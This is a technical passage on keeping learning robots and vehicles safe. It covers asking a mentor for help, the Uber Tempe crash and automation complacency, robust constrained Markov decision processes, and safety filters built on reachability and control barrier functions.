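If the robot asked whenever it needed help, nobody would have to watch it all the time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this can be safe. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Let $\mu_t(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in situation $x$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$. The agent's chance of surviving $T$ steps is the product of these probabilities, so many good steps cannot make up for one terrible one.

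Their first result is discouraging. In general, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor could always have avoided it. Their second result gives two conditions under which asking rarely is enough. One is that the mentor's rule must be simple enough to learn from examples in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. The other is that advice must carry over between similar situations:

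$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

where $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$. If two situations are nearly identical, using the advice for one in the other must be nearly as safe as asking again. Under both conditions, the agent's rate of asking falls to zero over time, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward.

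The agent becomes only as safe as the mentor, whose policy never changes. If pedestrians change their habits and the mentor's advice becomes dangerous, the guarantee still holds even if the agent fails as often as the mentor would. The second condition also requires a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to safety, which a trained network may not have.

An agent that asks for help only when it is unsure may not ask until after it has made a mistake. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it must reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, so the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and ran on to the wall. They then let the agent ask an expert for help whenever it was unsure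 which action to take. It rarely asked when it reached the coin, and made most of its requests at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

Asking for help at random moments worked better than asking when unsure, because some of the random requests came early enough to be useful. Further tests suggest that the agent's network did not represent the coin, since running right had always been enough to earn the reward. An agent can be completely confident because it never learned to notice what changed. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for deciding when to hand over control in conditions absent from training.

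Asking a person for help already works quite well in familiar conditions. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a robot arm that generates ten possible movements, predicts their results and has a vision-language model judge which match the instruction. Conformal prediction, the calibration method from the previous section, turns those judgments into a set of plausible options. If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks a question, such as which bin the cup belongs in. If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls.

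When the arm had to put a cup in a bin, people intervened on 6 per cent of steps, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 per cent with an older method of asking. For inserting a block, the figures were 5, 6 and 26 per cent. The reduction compared with a human watcher is modest, but nobody has to watch continuously. The set was meant to contain the right options 85 per cent of the time. Because the test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration data, the experiment does not show whether the robot would ask at the right moments in a different setting, such as somebody else's kitchen.

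### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 miles per hour | Looks down |
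| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
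| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. There was no crosswalk at that spot, and the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road.

Uber knew that people cross the road between junctions. Its operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training covered these encounters. The company relied on the operator to handle situations the car could not. It had programmed the one-second delay because of false alarms and expected the operator to take over during that second, but the car gave no warning when the delay began.

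The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor oversight of operators, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

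### How reliability erodes attention

The accident seems to reflect the conditions of the job as well as one employee's misconduct. The operator had completed that route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018, although it seldom checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second employee in each car.

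People monitor a machine less carefully when it seems to work, which psychologists call *automation complacency*. The NTSB cites studies that found it in simulated industrial plants and air traffic control, and investigations that found it in aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. This accident alone is weak evidence for the effect, because deliberately watching television goes beyond a lapse of attention, but the research across several industries is much stronger.

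Complacency undermines the common assumption that an operator will catch the same share of errors after a machine improves. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error once in 100 trips and the operator catches 90 per cent of these errors, so one trip in 1,000 ends in harm. Engineers then reduce the errors to one in 10,000 trips. If the operator still caught 90 per cent, one trip in 100,000 would end in harm. If the operator has grown used to a reliable car and now catches only 20 per cent, 8 trips in 100,000 end in harm. The car with its operator is still much safer than before, but eight times as dangerous as the company believes.

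The 90 per cent figure measured how people supervise an unreliable car. Improving the car changed how people supervised it, just as changing how a robot drives changes how pedestrians react to it. A guarantee that assumes a fixed human catch rate therefore depends on one more quantity that can change in use.

After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in the car and installed a camera that raises an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and cut the top speed in tests from 45 to 25 miles per hour. A car braking equally hard needs about a third of the distance to stop from 25 miles per hour as it does from 44. The company also stopped disabling the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking in self-driving mode. In Volvo's simulations of the accident, this automatic safety filter avoided the pedestrian in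 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

### When a supervisor counts towards the guarantee

Human approval works much better when nothing bad happens while the machine waits. Saunders and colleagues describe a version of their scheme in which the software blocks any action that might lead to an unfamiliar situation and sends it to a person to judge later. A draft email or a proposed change to a weekly treatment plan can wait for an hour. The person can read either one before it takes effect and can often undo it afterwards.

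A delivery robot at a kerb is in a similar position. It can wait there safely until a remote operator approves the crossing, but it cannot safely stop in the middle of the road to ask. If it requests approval for *every* crossing, it also avoids the weakness in the CoinRun experiment, because it does not have to recognise when it is confused.

A supervisor must be able to see the danger. If glare from an illuminated advertisement causes a robot to misread a traffic signal, someone who sees only the robot's camera image may misread it for the same reason. Multiplying the software's error rate by the supervisor's miss rate would then understate the risk, because the two tend to fail together. A second camera or a direct data link to the traffic signal would help more than having someone check the same image.

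A supervisor also needs enough time to react. The NTSB calculated that the Uber car could have stopped if the operator had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the bend. Someone already watching the road with a foot near the brake could do that, but a remote employee who first has to work out which of several robots needs help is far less likely to manage it. Supervision should count as protection only against dangers that become visible early enough for a person to notice them, decide and act, and for the machine to respond.

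A company could afford enough reviewers to handle the workload, but they would probably become complacent. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day with five crossings each, and each approval takes ten seconds. The approvals would take about 139 hours a day, or 18 people working eight-hour shifts. Each person would approve nearly 2,800 crossings per shift. If one crossing in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer would see a dangerous one only about every four shifts.

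The company can at least measure the effect by slipping recordings of dangerous crossings into the reviewers' queue. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a reviewer who catches all of 29 such test cases probably catches at least 90 per cent of dangers of that kind. To show a rate of 99 per cent, the reviewer would have to catch all of 299. Frequent test cases also keep reviewers alert, so the measured rate applies only while the tests continue. The company can no longer use that rate in its guarantee if it stops the tests or if the reviewers learn to recognise the recordings.

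## How is a guarantee written for conditions that differ from training?

A reviewer's catch rate and each transition probability in a robot's model of the street are single numbers that can become wrong. Robust methods replace each number with a range, then look for a policy whose guarantee holds across the whole range.

### Fast or slow

Suppose a delivery robot has one block left and can cover it fast or slowly. The robot loses 1,000 points if it injures someone. For each speed, the company has estimated the probability of an injury and the highest probability it considers possible.

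| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the block | 10 | 8 |
| Injury probability, estimated | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Injury probability, highest possible | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Expected total, estimated | 9 | 7.5 |
| Expected total, worst case | 0 | 7 |

An ordinary algorithm uses the estimates and picks the fast speed, because $10-1000\times 0.001=9$ beats 7.5. A robust algorithm compares the worst cases and picks the slow speed, with 7 against 0. If the estimates are right, the slow speed scores 1.5 points less per block. The robust choice depends heavily on the top of the range for the injury probability at high speed. If the company could show that this probability never exceeds 0.003, the two speeds would tie in the worst case.

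Suppose there is also a hard limit of 0.002 on the injury probability. Both speeds meet it under the estimates, but only the slow speed meets it in every possible world. This limit can rule out a speed even if that speed has the higher worst-case total. If the reward for a fast block rose from 10 to 20, the fast speed would have the higher worst-case total, 10 to 7, but would still break the limit in the worst case.

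### Working back from the last block

A real trip has many blocks, and a choice on one affects what can happen on the next. The standard tool for such problems is the Bellman equation. It defines the value $V(s)$ of a state as the best expected return from that state onwards, and calculates it from the values of the states that could come next:

$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right].$$

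The robust version replaces the single distribution $P(\cdot|s,a)$ with a set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ of possible distributions, and takes the worst of them for each action:

$$V(s)=\max_a \min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'}p(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right].$$

Researchers have studied robust Markov decision processes since the 1970s. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, based practical algorithms on this equation.

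Suppose the robot has two blocks left, an injury ends the trip, and there is no discounting. The last block is worth 7, as in the table. On the block before it, moving slowly guarantees $8-1+0.999\times 7\approx 13.99$ and moving fast guarantees $10-10+0.99\times 7=6.93$. The algorithm picks slow, stores 13.99 as the value of having two blocks left, and repeats the calculation for three blocks left.

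Each step now includes a search for the worst distribution, but this search doesn't take much computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost", which slightly understates the added time. In Iyengar's tests in *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), the robust calculation took about twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states, and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

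Iyengar also measured how much performance the robust policy gives up, on problems where the decision-maker chooses when to stop. The policy used a set of probabilities designed to contain the true ones with 95 per cent confidence. It earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary policy when the estimate was exactly right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states, which would explain why the robust policy gained so much in the worst case and lost so little when the estimate was right.

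### An adversary who moves second

The imaginary adversary picks the worst world after the designers have chosen a policy. This order suits a robot among people because people can react to the policy. If the robot starts to pass pedestrians closely and they step back, the transition probabilities change, but the guarantee still holds as long as the new probabilities lie inside the set. The designers therefore need to bound the pedestrians' reaction but don't have to predict it.

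The adversary can also pick a different world at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui compare this with an adversary who picks one world and keeps it. The fixed adversary better describes an unchanging street, but that problem seems hard to solve, so they solve the changing version, which may overstate the expected cost but never understates it. Among people, this overstatement has some value because it covers pedestrians who become bolder over three months. Iyengar makes a similar point about road traffic, where conditions may well have changed by the time a vehicle returns to the same place.

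The usual way of building the set loses much of this advantage. Nilim and El Ghaoui calculate the set from recorded transitions, assuming that the true transition probabilities stay constant. It therefore allows for errors in estimating those probabilities but not for later changes in them. Designers have to widen the set to cover such changes, but they cannot calculate from the recordings how much wider it should be. A later section discusses this problem.

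### Why the set must be rectangular

The robust Bellman equation is correct only if the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. Researchers call the set of probabilities it can choose from *rectangular* in this case, because the set contains every combination of the separate choices, just as a rectangle contains every combination of a horizontal and a vertical position within its sides.

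Some combinations of conditions often cannot occur. Suppose a street festival will take place at either the north or the south crossing. The injury probability is 0.01 there and 0.001 at the other crossing, so a robot that uses both faces a total risk of about 0.011 wherever the festival is. But the smallest rectangular set that contains both possibilities also contains a world with two festivals, where the risk is about 0.02. A robust algorithm using this set and a risk limit of 0.015 would reject the route, even though it is acceptable in both of the worlds that could occur.

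Iyengar gives a purer example, using an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The share of blue balls affects both the chance that the ball is not green and the chance that a ball which is not green is red. A rectangular set lets the adversary assume one share of blue balls for the announcement and another for the final colour. If the proportions can be anything, the probability of red then ranges from 1/9 to 1, although it is known to be 1/3.

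Designers accept this distortion because the alternative is usually too hard to compute. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that with a general set, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm stays fast on every large problem. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that rectangular sets are the only ones this kind of step-by-step equation can handle for every possible reward. Several proposed alternatives work only with restricted rewards, and then give the same worst case as the rectangular sets that contain them.

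In an *s-rectangular* set, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in that state can depend on one another. The best policy may then be random. Suppose a pedestrian will step either left or right, whatever the robot does, and the probability of injury is 0.01 if the robot and pedestrian go the same way and zero otherwise. Always turning left has a worst-case risk of 0.01, but choosing the direction by coin toss reduces it to 0.005.

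Choosing a direction by coin flip stops helping if the pedestrian watches the robot and reacts, because the worst-case pedestrian would step left whenever the robot turned left and right whenever it turned right. Among attentive people, designers therefore need the stricter *(s,a)-rectangular* set, where the adversary chooses separately for every action. For the less strict *s-rectangular* set, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives algorithms that run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers.

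All of this assumes a finite list of states, but positions and speeds on a street vary continuously. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) handles continuous states by building the set from a few simulators. A designer might supply one with attentive pedestrians, one with distracted pedestrians and one with people in a hurry, and the adversary can mix them differently in every state. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples, which is close to the best possible rate. The method includes no safety constraint, and its guarantee does not cover kinds of pedestrian that no mixture of the simulators produces.

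### When reward and safety have different worst worlds

A *robust constrained* Markov decision process adds a limit on cost that must hold in every world of the set:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_c(\pi,P)\le d.$$

The formula includes separate searches for the world that is worst for deliveries and the world that is worst for safety, and these can be different worlds. For example, pedestrians who stop and block the pavement disrupt deliveries more than pedestrians who dash across, but they are less dangerous.

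This difference can make the usual Lagrangian method, which adjusts a weight $\lambda$ on safety during training, fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an example of two states and two actions. Applied to a robot, the example gives one point for each step on the street and none for each step at a safety check. From the street, the robot can request a check, which takes one step and succeeds with a probability somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. The discount factor is 0.5. Suppose the company requires a discounted total of at least 0.2 check steps.

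The worst world for reward is the one where 75 per cent of requests succeed, because checks take the robot off the street. The worst world for safety is the one where only 25 per cent succeed. Let $R$ be the reward that a policy guarantees and $C$ the total of check steps that it guarantees. As the robot requests checks more often, $C$ rises and $R$ falls along the curve

$$R=\frac{3}{1+C}-1.$$

The best point on this curve that meets the requirement is $C=0.2$, where the robot requests a check on 89 per cent of its steps on the street and guarantees a reward of 1.5. But no value of $\lambda$ leads the Lagrangian method to this policy. The method maximizes $R+\lambda C$, and because the curve sags below the straight line between its ends, the maximum is always at one end. The robot never requests a check if $\lambda$ is below about 2.45, and if $\lambda$ is higher, it always requests one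 and guarantees a reward of only 1.45.

With a single known success rate, the curve becomes the straight line $R=2-C$ and the difficulty disappears. The best value calculated by adjusting $\lambda$ then equals the true optimum, a property called *strong duality*. In the robust example, adjusting $\lambda$ gives 1.509 instead of 1.5. This gap is tiny, and Ma and colleagues note that some Lagrangian algorithms may still succeed despite a gap. But without strong duality, the standard proof that such algorithms find the best safe policy no longer applies.

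A robot with a memory can reach 1.509. Before each trip it chooses at random, with a 10 per cent chance of requesting no checks and a 90 per cent chance of requesting them constantly. This meets the requirement on average in every world, although one trip in ten has no safety checks. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) proves more generally that policies without memory can be strictly worse than policies with memory when a robust problem has a constraint. The best action near the end of a trip may depend on how much of the safety requirement the robot has already met, which the robot cannot tell from its current position.

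### Algorithms and data

Ma and colleagues avoid $\lambda$ altogether. Their algorithm evaluates the current policy in the worst world for each quantity, then does one of the following:

- If the policy misses a safety requirement by more than a tolerance, the algorithm improves safety.
- If the policy is safe enough but its reward has fallen below the best so far, the algorithm improves reward.
- If both are satisfactory, the algorithm saves the policy and raises the reward target.

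After $T$ rounds, the remaining error is of order $1/\sqrt{T}+c$, where $c$ is the width of the uncertainty set, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that any two worlds in the set give to the same event. Further training shrinks the first term but not $c$, and the tolerance for safety violations contains a term of the same order. In the example with safety checks, $c$ is 0.5, half its maximum. The guarantee is therefore strong for small errors in the model but weak for the drastic ones that Chriat and Sun had in mind.

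Another method repeatedly halves a range of reward targets to find the highest one that a safe policy can meet. It converges without the leftover error, but according to *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025), it needs a lot of data, and such searches can fail when the estimates are noisy. That paper extends the guarantees to long-run average cost, where a collision late in a robot's life counts as much as an early one.

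Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the Lagrangian method and prove that it converges. They use one adversary, which picks a single world to play against the weighted sum of reward and safety. They also assume that in every world some policy meets the constraints with room to spare, and state that this closes the duality gap. That is true in any one fixed world, but the example with safety checks satisfies the assumption and still has a gap. With $\lambda=1$, every policy in that example scores exactly 1.8 against a single adversary, including the policy that never requests a check, because each step counts once, as street time or as check time. The proof therefore covers less than the paper states, though the algorithm did improve robustness in experiments.

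Ganguly and Ghosh give a bound on the data needed. They add the remaining safety budget to the robot's state, which supplies the missing memory, and then work backwards from the end of the trip. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and trips of $H$ steps, their method comes within $\varepsilon$ of its reward and safety targets using about

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^5}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. A trip twice as long needs 32 times as much data. For 1,000 states, five actions, 100 steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the formula gives 50 trillion samples. This is an upper bound, and a good deal less may be enough, but it is far from a number that anyone could collect on a pavement.

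The samples come from a simulator of the estimated world, so they show where the centre of the uncertainty set is but not how wide the set should be. The reward target is also lower than the true optimum, because it is the best reward among only those policies that meet the safety requirement on every possible trip. The coin-tossing robot would not meet the requirement on every trip.

These methods mostly concern the finished policy, but a robot that learns on the street also needs a limit on the harm it does while learning. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) gives the first such guarantee against an adversary who controls how the world responds. The total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode falls towards zero. The total can still grow without limit. If it grew as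 the square root of the number of episodes, for example, a robot with 10 units of violation after 100 episodes would have 100 units after 10,000.

### The cost of moving probability

Companies often have recordings of individual disturbances, such as how far each pedestrian stepped towards the robot, and no natural list of possible worlds. A distributionally robust guarantee can work directly from the recorded distribution $\hat q$, but it needs a measure of distance. One common choice is the *Wasserstein distance*, the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability:

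$$W(q,\hat q)=\min_{\Gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\xi,\hat\xi)\sim\Gamma}\left[\,|\xi-\hat\xi|\,\right].$$

Here $\Gamma$ is a plan that pairs each outcome $\hat\xi$ under $\hat q$ with an outcome $\xi$ under $q$. Moving 1 per cent of the probability by half a metre adds $0.01\times 0.5=0.005$ metres to the average distance moved. The *Wasserstein ball* of radius $\rho$ around $\hat q$ contains every distribution that can be reached from $\hat q$ by moving probability an average distance of at most $\rho$.

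Suppose a company records 1,000 pedestrians. Of these, 900 walk straight on, 99 step half a metre towards the robot and one steps a full metre. If the robot leaves a gap of one metre, it hits only the person who steps a full metre, so the estimated collision probability is 0.001. A radius of 0.005 metres lets the adversary move people by an average of 0.005 metres across all pedestrians. It causes the most collisions by pushing people who stepped half a metre another half metre. It can do this to 1 per cent of all pedestrians, which raises the worst-case collision probability to 0.011. With a gap of two metres, the adversary has to push people further to cause each collision, and the worst case is about 0.0037. A limit of 0.005 on the worst-case probability would therefore rule out the one-metre gap and permit the two-metre gap.

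In this example the worst distribution is easy to see. In general, the ball contains infinitely many distributions and nobody can check them one by one. A duality formula replaces that search with a much smaller one. If $h(\xi)$ is the harm from disturbance $\xi$ and $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ are the recordings, then under mild conditions

$$\max_{W(q,\hat q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[h(\xi)]=\min_{\eta\ge 0}\left\{\eta\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\xi}\left[h(\xi)-\eta\,|\xi-\xi_i|\right]\right\}.$$

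The penalty for each metre moved from the recording is a single number, $\eta$. For each recorded pedestrian separately, the algorithm finds the disturbance that would do the most harm after subtracting the penalty for the distance moved. It then adjusts $\eta$.

For the one-metre gap, the best penalty is $\eta=2$. The term $\eta\rho$ is 0.01, and the pedestrian who already collides contributes 0.001. Someone who stepped half a metre could cause a harm of 1 by stepping another half metre, but the penalty for that is also 1, so that person contributes nothing. For people who walked straight on, the penalty would be even larger, so they contribute nothing either. The total is 0.011, as before. Chriat and Sun's safety filter relies on a Wasserstein ball, as the next section explains.

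The choice of distance determines which surprises the guarantee can cover. One of the sets that Nilim and El Ghaoui use measures distance by relative entropy, $\sum_\xi q(\xi)\log\left(q(\xi)/\hat q(\xi)\right)$. If nobody in the recordings steps two metres sideways, $\hat q$ gives that step zero probability, and any distribution that includes it is infinitely far from $\hat q$ and so outside the set. The Wasserstein ball does contain distributions that include the step, but only at a low frequency. With a budget of 0.005 metres, the adversary can move one pedestrian in 1,000 by five metres, or one in 200 by one metre.

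### Weighing the possible worlds

Planning for the worst world is overly cautious if that world is very unlikely. In the example of the fast and slow robot, the company might think there is a 90 per cent chance that its estimates are right and a 10 per cent chance that the highest injury probabilities are the true ones.

A common method, *domain randomisation*, trains the policy in many simulated worlds and maximises its average performance across them. The average injury probability for moving fast is 0.0019, so moving fast has a higher expected total (8.1) than moving slowly (7.45). Moving fast also meets the hard limit of 0.002, although in one world in ten its injury probability is five times that limit.

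*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) describes a method that averages over chance events within each world as usual, then combines the worlds with a *risk measure* that gives extra weight to the bad ones. A well-known example is *conditional value at risk*, which averages over only a chosen worst fraction of the worlds. If that fraction is 20 per cent, the bad world makes up half of the average. The injury probability for fast movement then becomes 0.0055, which exceeds the limit, and its expected total falls to 4.5. Slow movement has an injury probability of 0.00075 and an expected total of 7.25, so the robot slows down.

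Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem in which an adversary can change the weights of the worlds, within bounds set by the risk measure. In the example, the adversary raises the weight of the bad world from 10 to 50 per cent. Applying the risk measure has the same effect as the adversary, so the software doesn't have to search for a worst case during training and can learn from data collected in a single environment. In simulated control tasks, the resulting policies stayed safe across a range of altered test conditions. But the adversary can only reweight worlds that the designers included, so a world that starts with zero weight stays at zero, however harmful it would be.

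### What a guarantee means for one pedestrian

Suppose a woman meets the slow robot twice a day. If each world in the uncertainty set describes a kind of person, and one of them describes her, her injury probability is at most 0.001 at each meeting. If the meetings are independent, her chance of at least one injury over the 730 meetings in a year could still reach 52 per cent. Keeping her yearly risk below one in 10,000 would require a limit of about one in 7 million per meeting.

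She is worse off if each world describes a whole population. An average injury probability of 0.001 could mean that 1 per cent of people face a probability of 0.1 every time they meet the robot and everyone else faces none. The company could truthfully say that its limit holds in every world of the set even if she were one of the 1 per cent.

A Wasserstein ball usually describes a population too. Someone who always steps a metre towards the robot has a personal distribution about 0.95 metres from the recorded one, while the ball in the example has a radius of 0.005 metres. The guarantee covers a population with slightly more people like her, but it doesn't limit her own risk. Risk-averse weighting can also allow her a risk above the limit. If the bad world in the last example represents people like her and everyone else is safe, the policy could pass a limit of 0.002 even though her injury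 probability is 0.004.

A guarantee of no failure in any world in the set does cover her at every meeting, as long as the set includes her behaviour. If the company cannot guarantee zero failures, it can still add a world in which every pedestrian behaves as she does. The limit on failures then has to hold for her, however few people walk as she does, and the robot may have to drive more slowly past everyone it cannot tell apart from her.

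## How does a safety filter enforce the guarantee on each action?

A company could train its delivery robot against a well-chosen uncertainty set and still be unable to confirm that the resulting neural network meets the theoretical guarantee. A safety filter, such as the diabetes shield or the Volvo's emergency braking, avoids this problem by replacing any proposed action that could lead to failure. The safety proof then needs to cover only the filter and the robot's physics, which are much simpler than the network.

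### Too late to brake

A car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs $v^2/2a=10$ metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 8 metres ahead and the car has no room to swerve, a collision is certain. But the car is outside the failure set until it hits the pedestrian, so a filter that checked only the present state would not intervene before the impact. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) make the same point in *The Safety Filter* with a drone that flies towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

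The filter therefore needs a *safe set*, which contains only some of the states that aren't failures. From every state in the set, the robot has some action that keeps it in the set, whatever disturbance occurs. The largest such set is the *maximal safe set*. For the car and a stationary pedestrian, it contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves enough room to stop.

An ideal filter allows any action that is certain to keep the next state inside the maximal safe set, and replaces all others. Hsu and colleagues prove that such a filter exists. They also show that training the policy for reward alone, with the filter in place, can do as well as solving the full problem of reward and safety together. The company could release a new policy every month and keep the same safety proof, as long as the robot's hardware and the range of possible disturbances stay the same.

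### A game against the worst disturbance

*Reachability analysis* finds the maximal safe set by working backwards from failure. Let $g(x)$ be the margin in state $x$, for example the distance to the nearest person, with negative values inside the failure set. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible:

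$$V(x)=\min\left\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d\in D}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\right\}.$$

Here $f(x,u,d)$ is the next state after action $u$ and disturbance $d$, and $D$ is the set of disturbances the designers allow for. As in the robust Bellman equation, the adversary moves second. The maximal safe set contains the states where $V(x)\ge 0$.

Suppose $D$ includes a wet road that limits the car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, and a pedestrian who walks towards the car at up to 1 metre per second. Contact must count as a failure only while the car is moving, because anyone can walk into a parked car and no state would otherwise be safe. In the worst case, the car takes 2.5 seconds and 12.5 metres to stop, and the pedestrian covers another 2.5 metres. The car therefore needs a gap of 15 metres, and at 18 metres $V$ is 3. If $D$ also included people who run at 3 metres per second, the car would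 need 20 metres, and the same state would be unsafe.

At ten checks a second, the car also travels a metre between checks, so the filter has to intervene up to a metre earlier. Hsu and colleagues warn that calculations in discrete steps can miss failures between the steps.

The simplest filter based on $V$ lets the policy act until $V$ reaches zero, then switches to the action with the highest value, such as full braking. $V$ is hard to calculate because the standard method stores a value for every point on a grid, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) reports that even the best such methods can typically handle at most six continuous variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables require a trillion values, and each extra pedestrian adds four more variables for position and velocity.

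### A speed limit that tightens near a person

*Control barrier functions* avoid the grid. The designer writes down a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when $h$ never decreases on the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the modern version, which also limits how fast $h$ can fall inside the set. In its simplest form, the condition is

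$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ can fall quickly. Near it, $h$ can fall only slowly, and on the boundary it cannot fall at all. For $h$ to qualify as a barrier function, the robot must have an action that meets this condition in every state.

The filter then looks for the action closest to the one the policy proposed:

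$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

If the proposed action already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter looks for the closest command that does. For most vehicles and robots, $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command, so this search is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed these programs for real-time use, with cars in mind.

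Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a person. Let $h$ be the distance beyond that metre, let $u$ be the robot's velocity away from the person, and set $\alpha$ to 1 per second. Without disturbances, the filter requires $u\ge-h$. At a distance of 1.5 metres, $h$ is 0.5, so the robot can approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes approaching at 0.3 metres per second, the filter changes nothing, and if it proposes 1, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5. At 1.1 metres, the limit is 0.1. A robot that always moves at the limit keeps getting closer to the 1-metre line but never crosses it.

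Now add a disturbance $\omega$, such as a slope that pushes the robot towards the person. The condition becomes

$$u+\omega\ge-h.$$

If the designers allow for a mean disturbance of $-0.3$ metres per second, the limit at $h=0.5$ tightens from $-0.5$ to $-0.2$. Suppose the policy always approaches as fast as the limit allows. A steady push of 0.3 cancels the allowance, so the robot again approaches the line without crossing it. With a steady push of 0.4, the motion becomes $\dot h=-h-0.1$. The robot crosses the line after about 1.8 seconds and settles at $h=-0.1$, which is 90 centimetres from the person. Without the allowance, it would have settled at 60 centimetres.

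The intrusion stops at 10 centimetres because the condition forces the robot back more strongly the further it goes past the line. Ames and colleagues regard this as a practical benefit of barrier functions, since noise and modelling errors will sometimes push a real system out of its safe set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to errors in the equations of motion. In the example, the depth of the intrusion is the unexpected part of the push divided by $\alpha$. Doubling $\alpha$ would halve it to 5 centimetres, but would also let the robot approach faster from further away.

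### When the filter has no safe answer

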